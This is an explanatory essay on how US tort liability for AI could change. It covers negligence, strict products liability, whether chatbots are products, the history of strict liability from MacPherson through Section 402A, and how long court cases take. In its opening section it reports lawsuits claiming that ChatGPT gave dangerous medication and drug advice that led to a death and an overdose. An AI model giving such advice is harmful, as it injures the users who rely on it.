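# How AI liability rules could change in the United States, and how long each route takes

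## What the liability rules are and who can change them

Tort law is the part of civil law under which an injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, judges have made most of it case by case, and *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* (Cohen, 2003) described it as "almost exclusively state law". Its rules are general enough to cover new technologies, so someone harmed by an AI system can sue without waiting for an AI statute. The law is much less settled on what they must prove and against whom.

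In an imaginary case, a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can take each day, and it replies with three times the safe maximum. She takes that amount for a week and damages her liver. Some real lawsuits are similar. Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, cut her anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams towards zero with ChatGPT's help and died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Her parents have sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a suit in which the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, blames the chatbot for his overdose. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the dose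 at issue was only 0.25 to 0.5 milligrams of the sedative Xanax. According to the complaint, the danger came from combining it with kratom, a herbal drug he had already taken, so a dose that is unremarkable for one person can be dangerous for another.

### Negligence

The woman's safest claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that what counts as reasonable depends on how foreseeable and grave the harm was and how burdensome the missing safeguard would have been. A jury would consider whether the company tested the chatbot on dosage questions, whether earlier users had reported wrong answers, and what it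 would have cost to check the figures against a drug database. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

The plaintiff (the person who sues) has difficulty getting evidence, because the company holds the test records and user complaints. Ramakrishnan expects that when a chatbot behaves badly enough, she will probably find enough proof of carelessness to reach a jury. But the cost of finding it lowers the settlement she can get and may stop her from suing. He would let the jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, without expert testimony about what the engineers did wrong.

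### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to inherently dangerous work such as blasting, and to makers and sellers of defective products. Some scholars would extend the rule for dangerous work to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would then withhold useful capabilities, because they would bear the full cost of misuse but capture only part of the benefit their models bring to others. Most of the argument over chatbots is about the rule for defective products.

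Products liability is the body of law on harm from defects in manufacture, design or warnings. The textbook *Products Liability* lists three theories that plaintiffs typically plead together: breach of warranty, negligence and strict products liability. Warranty is a contract claim that requires a sale of goods, and sellers can disclaim much of it, so it is poorly suited to a free chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the usual elements of strict products liability: a commercial seller sold a product, the product was defective when sold, and the defect caused the plaintiff's injury.

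A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Liability for this kind of defect really is strict. A chatbot might have a manufacturing defect if one corrupted copy of the model gave out wrong doses while every other copy answered correctly. The woman's chatbot, though, probably ran as its developer built it.

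Her better argument is a design defect claim, that the chatbot was unsafe as designed. Courts have two main tests for such claims. The consumer expectations test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit discussed in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), rely on this test. The risk-utility test weighs a design's benefits against its dangers, and usually considers whether a safer alternative was feasible. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some version of it for design claims. The woman's lawyer might propose a chatbot that refuses to go above the maximum dose on the label. The company might answer that many patients benefit from frank replies, including those whose doctors prescribe more than the label allows.

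A warning defect is a failure to tell users about risks that are not obvious. The warning must be reasonable. If a user asked a chatbot about pills, a jury might not accept a line under the chat window saying that answers may contain mistakes. Some courts also expect a maker that learns of a substantial danger after release to warn users about it, so reports of earlier overdoses would matter.

For design and warnings, then, strict liability comes close to negligence, so a ruling that chatbots are products would help the woman less than the word "strict" suggests. It would still help, because the trial would focus on the chatbot rather than on its engineers' conduct, and she could seek damages from companies further up the supply chain. Sharkey argues that the developer of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies build on) may count as the supplier of a defective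 component. If the chatbot belonged to a pharmacy chain that had licensed another company's model, both companies might have to pay damages.

### What existing law leaves open

Nobody knows yet whether the woman can sue under products liability, which covers products and leaves services to negligence. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Courts originally excluded services to protect people such as doctors and architects, who sell individual judgment. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected products claims by readers who became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild ones. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges thought the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a chart, and held that its content was "pure thought and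 expression". Sharkey notes that later courts threw out similar claims over diet books and nursing textbooks. The woman's case closely resembles a claim over a wrong dose in a nursing textbook.

Sharkey would ask instead whether the thing is mass-produced and exposes many people to the same risk. On that view ChatGPT is a product, while a system fine-tuned on one law firm's files looks more like a service. Trial judges handling social media suits have split over the product-or-service question. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge dismissed the products claims because one cannot touch a platform, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. Another California judge, in a suit against Snapchat over fentanyl deaths, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims go forward. OpenAI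 has argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), doubt that any single classification will work for all AI and expect different uses to need different rules.

Duty is easy to establish for liver damage, because everyone owes a general duty not to cause foreseeable physical injury by carelessness. It is harder to establish if the woman notices the mistake in time and suffers only weeks of panic, or loses only the money she spent on pills. Negligence law protects against purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan concludes that without new doctrine some victims of harmful AI behavior would have no remedy against anyone. He proposes that courts base new duties on criminal law and the law of intentional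 wrongs, so that a developer must take care not to release a model that, for example, defrauds people.

The law is even less settled on what an AI company owes to people who didn't use its chatbot. The woman might pass the chatbot's figure on to her sister, who then falls ill, or a man might tell the chatbot that he means to poison someone. A suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raises a question similar to the one in the poisoning example. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

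Causation has two parts. The woman must show that she probably would not have been injured without the chatbot's answer, and that the injury was closely enough connected to the company's fault for the law to hold the company responsible. Chat logs help her with the first part, since they record what the chatbot told her and when. They don't show whether she had seen the same wrong figure elsewhere, or whether she drank heavily that week. Proof can be harder when the victim was already ill. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy also kills patients who never change their medication, so a defendant in a case like Wan's could dispute the cause. The opacity of AI models may be less of a problem than people fear. Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can decide a case without working out how the model reached its answer, wherever liability depends on outcomes and on whether conduct was reasonable.

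Misuse gives the company another defence. If the woman had pretended to be a nurse to get past a refusal, most states would reduce her damages by her share of the blame, and a few would bar her claim. When a third party does the damage, liability depends largely on what the maker could foresee. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the United States Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could owe a warning about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey draws a lesson from the case for AI developers who learn that customers are using their models to cause harm. State courts don't have to follow *DeVries*, however, because it arose under maritime law, one of the few areas in which federal judges make tort rules themselves.

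### Who makes tort law

State courts are the main source of liability rules. Their decisions make up the common law, the law that judges create in deciding cases, and a state's highest court has the final say on it. Only an appellate decision is binding precedent, meaning one that lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow. The rulings on Meta and Snapchat came from trial judges and bind nobody outside those suits. The same would be true of a trial ruling in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brought together a group of suits against OpenAI. Courts also depend on litigants to bring them questions, and if a case settles, the court doesn't decide the questions it raised.

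A state legislature can override its courts by statute, within the limits of the state constitution. It can define a duty, forbid a defence, or create a private right of action, which lets injured people sue rather than leaving enforcement only to officials. It can act before anyone is injured. A court's new rule normally applies to the case that prompted it, but a new statute usually covers only later injuries, so a law passed next year would probably come too late for the woman.

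Congress can preempt, or override, liability rules made by state courts and legislatures. A federal statute can include a savings clause, which preserves named kinds of state law, such as tort claims. Congress can also create federal claims. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules borrowed from products liability.

Two private bodies write rules that have no legal force by themselves. The American Law Institute, a society of judges, practising lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which summarise the common law and which courts may adopt or ignore. The best-known provision, Section 402A, set out a rule of strict liability for defective products in 1965. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, drafts model statutes called uniform acts, which have no effect in a state until it enacts them. Both bodies worked on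 the Uniform Commercial Code, whose warranty rules bind sellers because state legislatures enacted them.

Federal courts have limited power over these rules. They hear many tort suits because the parties come from different states, but since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) they have had to apply state law in such cases. If a state's highest court has not ruled on a question, a federal judge predicts how it would rule, and the state's courts are free to disagree. For example, SCOCAblog reports that two California courts treated the Uber app as mainly a service, while a federal court applying California law held that it was a product. Even the United States Supreme Court cannot make a binding ruling on whether a chatbot is a product under California tort law.

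### Four kinds of change and two measures of time

A court or legislature settles an open question by giving a definite answer where none exists. A state supreme court would do this by holding either that chatbots are products or that they are services. California's AB 316, a 2025 statute, bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. That rules out one defense in the woman's case but does not affect the dispute over her own conduct.

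Widening liability means making defendants pay where settled law would not hold them liable, or reducing what plaintiffs must prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) dates the major expansion to the 1960s, when states began to adopt strict liability for products. A current example is California's SB 243, which lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone further by making developers liable to people who never used the system, no matter how careful the developer had been, if a human who did what the system did would be at fault.

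Narrowing liability still lets people sue, but it reduces what a claim is worth or which cases it covers. Many states have done this since the 1980s through what supporters call tort reform, for instance by capping damages. The version proposed for AI would protect developers who meet an approved safety standard, as in California's SB 813. An injured person could still sue, but a company certified as meeting the standard would have a strong defence.

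Once a claim is abolished, no one can bring it, however careless the defendant was. Some people want immunity for AI modelled on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal statute that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. Abraham and Sharkey reject blanket immunity for AI. Under immunity, the woman would bear the whole cost of her injury.

The same holding can fall into different categories in different states, so changes have to be counted state by state. For example, a decision that software is a product settles an open question in a state where courts have not ruled on it, but widens liability in a state whose highest court has already called software a service.

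Two figures describe how fast a rule changes. Time to first binding rule is the number of years from the start of an effort until Congress, or one state's highest court or legislature, makes a binding rule. Time to majority adoption is the number of years from then until at least 26 states have the rule. Suppose lawyers first argue in 2026 that chatbots are products, one state supreme court agrees in 2031, and the twenty-sixth state follows in 2043. The time to first binding rule is five years and the time to majority adoption is twelve. If Congress imposes the rule nationwide, the time to majority adoption is zero.

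Both figures depend on judgment calls. The start of an effort could be the first article that proposed the rule, the first lawsuit or the first bill, and choosing an earlier starting point can add decades. Efforts that never produce a binding rule have no value for the first figure, so an average of the successful efforts will make the next attempt look faster than it is likely to be.

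## How strict products liability became law, 1916 to 1998

American judges took decades to decide that manufacturers must pay for injuries their defective products cause, however careful the manufacturers were. After California's highest court adopted that rule in 1963, about forty states followed in little more than ten years. This is the closest precedent for a new AI liability rule. Judges made most of the change, manufacturers held nearly all the evidence, and a Restatement spread the rule from state to state.

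### MacPherson and the duty to strangers

In the nineteenth century a manufacturer could sometimes defeat an injured person's claim because it had sold the product to someone else. This defence rests on privity, the principle that only the parties to a contract can sue over what it supplied. English judges applied it in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) to a mail-coach driver who sued the contractor responsible for keeping his coach in repair. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010) describes an American example. In 1888 a new threshing machine broke apart on a Missouri farm and killed a man named Heizer, who was feeding grain into it for the farmer. His widow sued the maker and lost because only the farmer had a contract with the company. Sellers of poison were liable to anyone it harmed, but the state's Supreme Court would not extend that rule to threshers.

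Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not inspected it. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals drew a general rule from the state's precedents, which began with a mislabelled poison and later covered a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when made carelessly, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker owes those people reasonable care. Buick knew that people other than the dealer would use its cars, since a dealer buys cars to resell them.

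Cardozo presented all this as settled New York law. MacPherson still had to prove carelessness, and the court left open whether the wheel's manufacturer would have owed him the same duty. A similar question arises today when one company builds a chatbot on another's model.

Almost every American court eventually adopted Cardozo's view, according to Ausness (2018) in *Sailing Under False Colors*, and the first Restatement of Torts included it in 1934. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, finds that for thirty years New York's intermediate appeal courts narrowed the decision about as often as they applied it, while courts in many other states accepted it faster. So a ruling from a state's highest court can be binding for a long time before people in that state fully benefit from it.

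Scholars dispute whether privity was ever much of a barrier. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, surveyed the reported state cases from 1850 to 1916 and found that courts rejected the privity defence far more often than they accepted it, especially for medicine, food and clothing. She argues that carelessness was the general test from the start, and that privity mattered mostly for services and for some injured workers. She blames the familiar story on treatise writers who mistook the exceptions for the rule. Drake, by contrast, writes that every state limited a maker's liability to its direct buyers, except for inherently dangerous goods.

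Lahav has the better evidence. Heizer was working on someone else's farm, which is close to the kind of case she sets aside. Cardozo also cited a 1911 Kentucky decision in favour of a woman hurt by a defective car. Published appeals leave out victims whose lawyers told them not to sue, so privity may have deterred more claims than it defeated. But if she is roughly right, 1916 was not a turning point, and an estimate of how long strict liability took should start later.

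### Traynor and the exploding bottle

Gladys Escola, a waitress in a California restaurant, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut it deeply. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages, according to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*. She sued the bottling company for negligence, and a jury awarded her $2,900.

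Escola couldn't say what the bottling company had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the majority of the California Supreme Court still upheld her award under *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. A chemical engineer from the glass company had testified that it tested about one bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, when the normal pressure was under 50, and that its tests were nearly infallible. This helped Escola, because if careful testing would find almost any flaw, a flawed bottle suggested that someone had been careless.

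Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning roundabout. Juries could find negligence even when the company showed that it had taken precautions, so in practice the courts were already imposing liability without fault, and he wanted them to do it openly. He wrote that a manufacturer can foresee some hazards and prevent others from recurring, while the public can't. An injury may ruin the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. An injured person also knows too little about the factory to answer the company's evidence of care.

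Traynor added two arguments from existing law. California already made it a crime to sell adulterated food, even without proof of fault, and he saw no reason to protect people from bad food but not from other dangerous goods. Retailers were also already liable to their customers without fault under the implied warranty that comes with a sale. They could recover the money from the wholesaler or manufacturer, so one injury might lead to a chain of lawsuits that ended with the manufacturer paying, and a direct claim against the manufacturer would be cheaper.

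His opinion was a concurrence, so it was not binding, and Ausness reports that it went largely unnoticed at the time. His court adopted the rule nineteen years later.

### What the professors added

In between, scholars developed much of the argument for strict liability. George Priest, a Yale law professor, told their story in two articles in the 1980s, which *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) summarises and defends. Priest called their idea enterprise liability. It held that a business should bear the losses its products cause, because it can prevent some of them and spread the rest through its prices. The workers' compensation statutes of the early twentieth century had already applied similar reasoning to injuries at work. In the 1930s, reformers tried and failed to extend that model to car accidents.

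Priest gives most of the credit to three men. Fleming James attacked the fault system in articles in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1956 he and Fowler Harper published a treatise on torts that collected a huge number of cases in which courts had already made exceptions to the fault requirement. Lawyers could cite the treatise and judges could follow it, and Priest thinks it did more than the articles. Friedrich Kessler wrote about contracts of adhesion, the standard forms that a large company offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. He argued that courts that enforced such terms in the name of free contract were letting companies write their own law. William Prosser, the leading torts scholar of the day, combined these ideas in a 1960 article that urged strict liability for manufacturers and predicted that courts would adopt it.

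While these men were writing, judges were extending warranty law. Warranty made sellers liable without fault, but a seller could disclaim it, and a buyer's relatives usually couldn't rely on it. Ausness describes how courts dropped the privity requirement one kind of product at a time. Washington's Supreme Court did so for food in 1913. In the 1950s other courts did so for hair dye, soap and home permanents, and by 1958 a few had done so for cinder blocks and electric cable.

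### Henningsen and Greenman

Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth in May 1955. His wife Helen was driving it when it veered off the road and hit a brick wall. She was not a party to the purchase contract, which her husband had signed and which excluded almost every claim for injury. According to the New Jersey Courts' history of the case, warranties of the period were narrow, non-negotiable forms.

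The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the couple against both the dealer and the manufacturer in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960), in an opinion by Justice Francis. According to *Sales*, Odgers's law review note on the decision, the two main holdings were that the disclaimer was void as against public policy and that the implied warranty protected the buyer, his family, and anyone else who used the car with his consent. Francis relied heavily on Kessler and also cited James. The decision appeared at almost the same time as Prosser's article, and Priest thinks the coincidence caused a sensation because a court seemed to have confirmed Prosser's prediction immediately.

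*Henningsen* imposed liability without fault, but in the language of contract. California dropped that language three years later, in a case brought by William Greenman. His wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, in 1955. In 1957 he was turning a piece of wood on it when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. He notified the manufacturer of his claim about ten and a half months later, and a jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer appealed, arguing that he had not given notice of a breach of warranty within a reasonable time, as California's sales statute required.

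In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Traynor wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court. He reasoned that the notice rule governed dealings between buyers and sellers, and would be a trap for an injured person who had never dealt with the manufacturer. Greenman therefore kept his warranty claim, which was enough to uphold the verdict. But Traynor also announced that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it sells an article, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the article injures someone. He listed fourteen decisions on goods ranging from a vaccine to a skirt, and admitted that the judges had usually relied on warranty. He argued that they had nonetheless ignored both the lack of a contract and the sellers' disclaimers, which showed that contract law was no longer the real basis of the liability.

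Both cases were ordinary accident suits, and each took five to six years from the purchase or the injury to a final ruling. Greenman could have won on a narrower ground, so the landmark decision depended on a judge who wanted to reach the question of strict liability and had been thinking about it since 1944.

### How Section 402A grew from food to any product

As Reporter for the American Law Institute's revision of its Restatement of Torts, Prosser wrote the drafts. The 1961 draft would have imposed strict liability only on sellers of food. In 1962 he added products for intimate bodily use, such as hair dye. In 1964, after *Greenman*, the Institute approved a version that covered "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user or consumer, and published it in 1965 as Section 402A.

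The section applies to anyone in the business of selling the product. It holds the seller liable for physical harm to people or property even if "the seller has exercised all possible care" and even if the victim bought nothing from the seller. These two provisions remove the two main obstacles, proof of carelessness and privity. Prosser left the definition of "defective" to the official comments, which are vague in places.

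A Restatement is supposed to summarise the law, and Prosser supported this one with forty cases that he said showed a rush towards strict liability. Nobody checked them for two decades. When Priest did, he found that at most eight supported strict products liability. Three clearly endorsed it (*Henningsen*, *Greenman* and a 1963 New York decision) and five possibly did. In the other thirty-two, the courts had only relaxed privity and allowed claims for negligence or breach of an implied warranty.

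Priest concluded that Prosser had wildly exaggerated the trend and that the Institute had accepted his word uncritically. The economist and law professor Keith Hylton has suggested that the members may have acted knowingly, to speed up a change already under way. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, treats it as well known that Section 402A was a reform, not a description of existing law. The thin support didn't slow the rule's adoption, because judges who would have hesitated to follow two or three state courts were willing to follow the Institute, which in 1964 represented the conservative legal establishment.

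### The spread, in years

By Priest's count, fourteen states had adopted strict products liability within three years, and the number had tripled after about a decade. Pushaw gives a similar figure of 41 states within ten years.

| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| *MacPherson*: negligence without a contract | 1916 | – |
| Traynor's concurrence in *Escola* | 1944 | 28 |
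| *Henningsen*: strict liability in warranty | 1960 | 16 |
| *Greenman*: strict liability in tort | 1963 | 3 |
| American Law Institute approves Section 402A | 1964 | 1 |
| 14 states have the rule | 1967 | 3 |
| About 42 states have the rule | about 1974 | 7 |
| Restatement (Third) on products liability | 1998 | 24 |

The first binding rule took 19 years if the effort began with Traynor's concurrence, 33 years if it began around 1930, when scholars started to develop enterprise liability, and three years if it began with Prosser's 1960 article. If *Henningsen* counts as the first binding rule, the figures are 16, 30 and zero years.

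The twenty-sixth state must have adopted strict products liability between 1967 and about 1974. In 1973 Montana's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Brandenburger v. Toyota Motor Sales* and noted that a majority of states already had it. If adoptions came at a steady rate of about four a year, the twenty-sixth came in about 1970. That would put majority adoption roughly seven years after *Greenman*, and certainly no more than about ten.

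These counts depend somewhat on which court rulings are included. At the start of 1966, the only authority for strict liability in Texas and Ohio came from lower courts or from federal judges predicting what the state's highest court would do. A researcher who included such states would date the change earlier than one who waited for a binding precedent.

### Where statutes came in

Drake describes the change as a revolution from the top, led by professors and state supreme court judges. That is accurate for most states. Missouri's Supreme Court, for instance, adopted strict liability in 1969, so a man in Heizer's position could then have made a claim without proving carelessness or a contract.

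Legislatures played a larger part in this change than the usual account suggests. Traynor relied on a criminal food statute in 1944, and in *Greenman* he had to explain why a sales statute did not bar the claim. By the mid-1960s most states were enacting the Uniform Commercial Code, and several writers protested that judges were changing the Code without the legislature's consent. One of them thought the Code's warranty rules would have produced the same results.

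A handful of legislatures adopted the rule by statute. Georgia passed a law in 1968 that makes manufacturers liable to anyone their goods injure, regardless of privity. Maine and Arkansas enacted strict liability in 1973 and South Carolina in 1974. Maine's statute closely follows the wording of Section 402A, and South Carolina's legislators declared that the section's official comments expressed their intent. All four states acted after the Institute had published a text they could copy, and they made up about a tenth of the states that had the rule by the mid-1970s.

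Five states never adopted strict liability in tort and instead widened warranty law, as the law professor Kyle Graham has pointed out. The usual list is Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to adopt the rule in 1980 because it thought the legislature had settled the matter by enacting the Uniform Commercial Code. The Massachusetts legislature abolished the privity requirement for warranty claims, which gave injured people much the same remedy. North Carolina's legislature barred strict liability in tort for products in 1995. The few remaining states adopted the rule late, including Wyoming, whose Supreme Court did so in 1986.

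### Design defects and the retreat of 1998

Section 402A worked well for manufacturing defects such as a cracked bottle. In the late 1960s, however, lawyers began to argue that whole lines of cars or machines were defectively designed, and in the 1970s many courts extended strict liability to missing warnings.

Scholars dispute whether Prosser and his advisers intended this. Priest thinks they did not. Of the 54 example cases in the official comments, 51 concerned manufacturing defects, mostly in food or products for bodily use. The comments also kept the defence that the victim knew of the danger and accepted it. Nobody seriously objected to the section, including lawyers who defended companies. Some of those lawyers would presumably have complained if they had expected it to reach the design of every car.

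Green disagrees. He argues that the drafters asked whether a product had failed in use and weren't thinking about kinds of defect. In his view, a gun that goes off when nobody has touched the trigger is defective, and the court needn't ask whether the fault lay in the design or the factory. The pattern of examples shows only that most earlier cases concerned spoiled food. Pushaw prefers Priest's reading but grants that nobody can settle the question, because neither the text nor the comments address it.

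The original opinion in *Greenman* supports Green on one point. Pushaw, following Priest, classes the Shopsmith's defect as a manufacturing defect. But the plaintiff's experts testified that the screws holding the lathe together were inadequate and that there were better ways to fasten it, and Traynor wrote of a defect "in design and manufacture". A modern lawyer would call that a design claim with a safer alternative. Priest and Green agree, however, that nobody in 1964 expected Section 402A to determine how much safety manufacturers had to build into a car.

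Courts had to find their own test for defective design. Some adopted the consumer expectations test, using words that Prosser had written for another purpose. Others followed John Wade, a law professor who later succeeded Prosser as Reporter, and used the risk-utility test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court let a plaintiff succeed under either test.

The American Law Institute returned to the subject in 1998 with the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Its Reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, kept strict liability for manufacturing defects. For designs, the plaintiff must now identify a reasonable alternative design, and the jury weighs the risks it would have removed against its extra cost. Liability for warnings depends on whether reasonable instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Green says the design test is a negligence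 balancing test, and Ausness would go further and drop the language of strict liability for designs and warnings.

Two other provisions of the 1998 text matter for software. One defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, only when people distribute and use them in a similar way. The other lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without deciding whether the defect was in its design or its manufacture. Ramakrishnan wants juries to draw a similar inference when a chatbot plainly malfunctions.

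The new test divided the profession. Ellen Wertheimer and Frank Vandall, both products liability scholars, accused the Reporters of abandoning the 1964 reform, and other critics added that most courts had not been requiring proof of an alternative design. Henderson and Twerski could answer, drawing on Priest's history, that they were returning to what the drafters had meant, but Twerski has since given up that claim. The remaining defence is a practical one, that nobody can call a design too dangerous without comparing it with another, and a jury that makes this comparison is judging whether the maker chose reasonably.

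Legislatures had been moving in the same direction. New Jersey, where *Henningsen* was decided, passed a products liability statute in 1987 that protects a maker when no practical and feasible alternative design existed. Texas has required proof of a safer alternative design since 1993, and Indiana returned to negligence for design and warning claims in 1995. Wisconsin followed with a statute in 2011. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin, the state's Supreme Court reads it as a mixture of the Second and Third Restatements, under which consumer expectations still matter. Such statutes accompanied the broader tort reform laws of the 1980s and after. Drake (2013), in *Tort Reform and American Political Economy*, judges that this reaction thwarted the larger aims of the expansion of liability, although the main changes to liability lasted.

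### Rival explanations of the speed

Pushaw, who describes Priest as a friend and mentor, attributes the adoption of strict liability to agreement among scholars in the late 1950s. Gary Schwartz, David Owen and Graham instead see it as the last step in a gradual political movement that began with the New Deal, grew with postwar distrust of big business and matured in the liberal 1960s. Pushaw replies that courts could have been just as sympathetic to consumers in 1938 or 1952, when none adopted the rule, and that its adoption by 41 states in ten years was hardly gradual. He objects on similar grounds to William Landes and Richard Posner's explanation that strict liability was an efficient response to complex factory goods, noting that those goods had been spreading since the late nineteenth century.

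His reply answers the claim that politics alone set the date, but it is weaker against a slow cause with a delayed effect, such as the one Drake proposes. Reform-minded professors taught the law students of the 1920s, who became the judges of the 1950s and 1960s. A change in legal education could therefore take thirty years to show up in the case reports, and then show up in many states at about the same time.

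Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey give the main role to plaintiffs' lawyers, who had the most to gain. Their national association, founded in 1946, ran an exchange in the 1960s where members shared information about recent cases, strategy and expert witnesses. Pushaw answers that the lawyers took their arguments from James and his colleagues, and Drake finds no planned litigation like the NAACP's against segregation. Both objections concern where the rule came from. Rubin and Bailey's account still explains well what happened after 1964, since somebody had to bring a case in each state before its court could adopt the rule. Pushaw adds that federal changes to class actions in 1966, and to the handling of related suits in 1968, made products cases far more profitable.

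### The conditions that made the change fast

Courts asked to adopt the rule had little left to work out. Scholars had spent twenty-five years developing the arguments, James and Harper had collected the precedents, and after 1965 a judge could adopt the whole rule by citing one short section. Because the Institute had published that section, citing it also protected a cautious judge from the charge of making policy.

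Strict liability also looked like a small change, because most people injured by a manufacturing defect were already recovering something through *res ipsa loquitur* or a broad reading of warranty law. Companies did not fight it. Its large effects, on designs and warnings, came after most states had adopted it. AI companies are unlikely to be surprised in the same way, and OpenAI is already disputing that ChatGPT is a product.

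Graham also points to the many suits over exploding, shattered or chipped bottles from the 1940s to the 1960s. These cases were simple to understand, reached courts everywhere, and repeatedly showed how hard it was for victims to find carelessness in a factory they had never seen. Lawyers had claims from paying clients in every state and a network for sharing information, so they could raise the question of strict liability in one state supreme court after another within a few years.

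Lastly, few legislatures kept courts from adopting strict liability. Where a legislature had passed a relevant statute, as in Delaware, judges could refuse to adopt the rule, but most courts read the sales laws as leaving room for a separate rule in tort. Drake dates organised opposition to the mid-1970s, when small manufacturers facing higher insurance premiums began to ask Congress for relief. By then about forty states already had the rule. With AI, by contrast, California's legislature had passed liability statutes by 2025, before any state's highest court had decided whether a chatbot is a product.

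## Changing the rules through the courts

Suppose the woman whose chatbot tripled her painkiller dose sues its developer in California and wants a ruling other judges must follow on whether a chatbot is a product. If each stage takes its usual time and the case doesn't settle, she will wait about seven years for that ruling.

### From complaint to supreme court

In her complaint, she describes what happened and lists her claims. The company will probably respond with a motion to dismiss, which California lawyers call a demurrer, arguing that she would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. The judge hears no witnesses and usually rules within six months to a year of filing. The dispute over products and services first comes up at this stage because a judge can largely decide it from a description of the chatbot.

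Any claim that survives goes to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and have its witnesses answer questions under oath. Access to the company's test records, which the woman can't otherwise see, is much of what she gains by defeating the motion. Discovery often takes one to two years. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

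Trials usually last weeks, but federal civil suits take a median of about three years to get from filing to trial, according to the courts' administrative office. California's courts aim to finish ordinary civil suits within two years but exempt complex ones, including the grouped suits against OpenAI.

The loser can then appeal. The median federal appeal takes about ten months, and civil appeals in California's Court of Appeal take roughly a year and a half. State supreme courts choose most of their cases. California's has up to 90 days to decide whether to hear a case, accepts only a few per cent of requests, and often takes about two years to decide the cases it accepts.

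| Stage | Usual duration | Whom a ruling binds |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | 6 to 12 months from filing | The parties |
| Discovery and summary judgment | About 2 years | The parties |
| Trial | Weeks, sometimes two months | The parties |
| Appeal | 10 to 18 months | Lower courts, if the court publishes its opinion |
| Request for supreme court review | 2 to 3 months | Nobody, if the court refuses |
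| Supreme court decision | About 2 years | Every court applying that state's law |

A published opinion of California's Court of Appeal binds every trial judge in the state. The court publishes only a small share of its opinions, though, and lawyers generally can't cite the rest as authority.

Plaintiffs who lose early can get a binding ruling sooner than plaintiffs who win early. If the judge dismisses the woman's whole case, she can appeal immediately and might have a supreme court decision within five years of filing. If she defeats the motion, the company normally has to wait until after the trial to appeal. Most cases end before then, and only about one federal civil suit in a hundred reaches trial. Rulings that favor plaintiffs therefore tend to stay at the trial level, where they bind nobody else.

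### Shortcuts to a higher court

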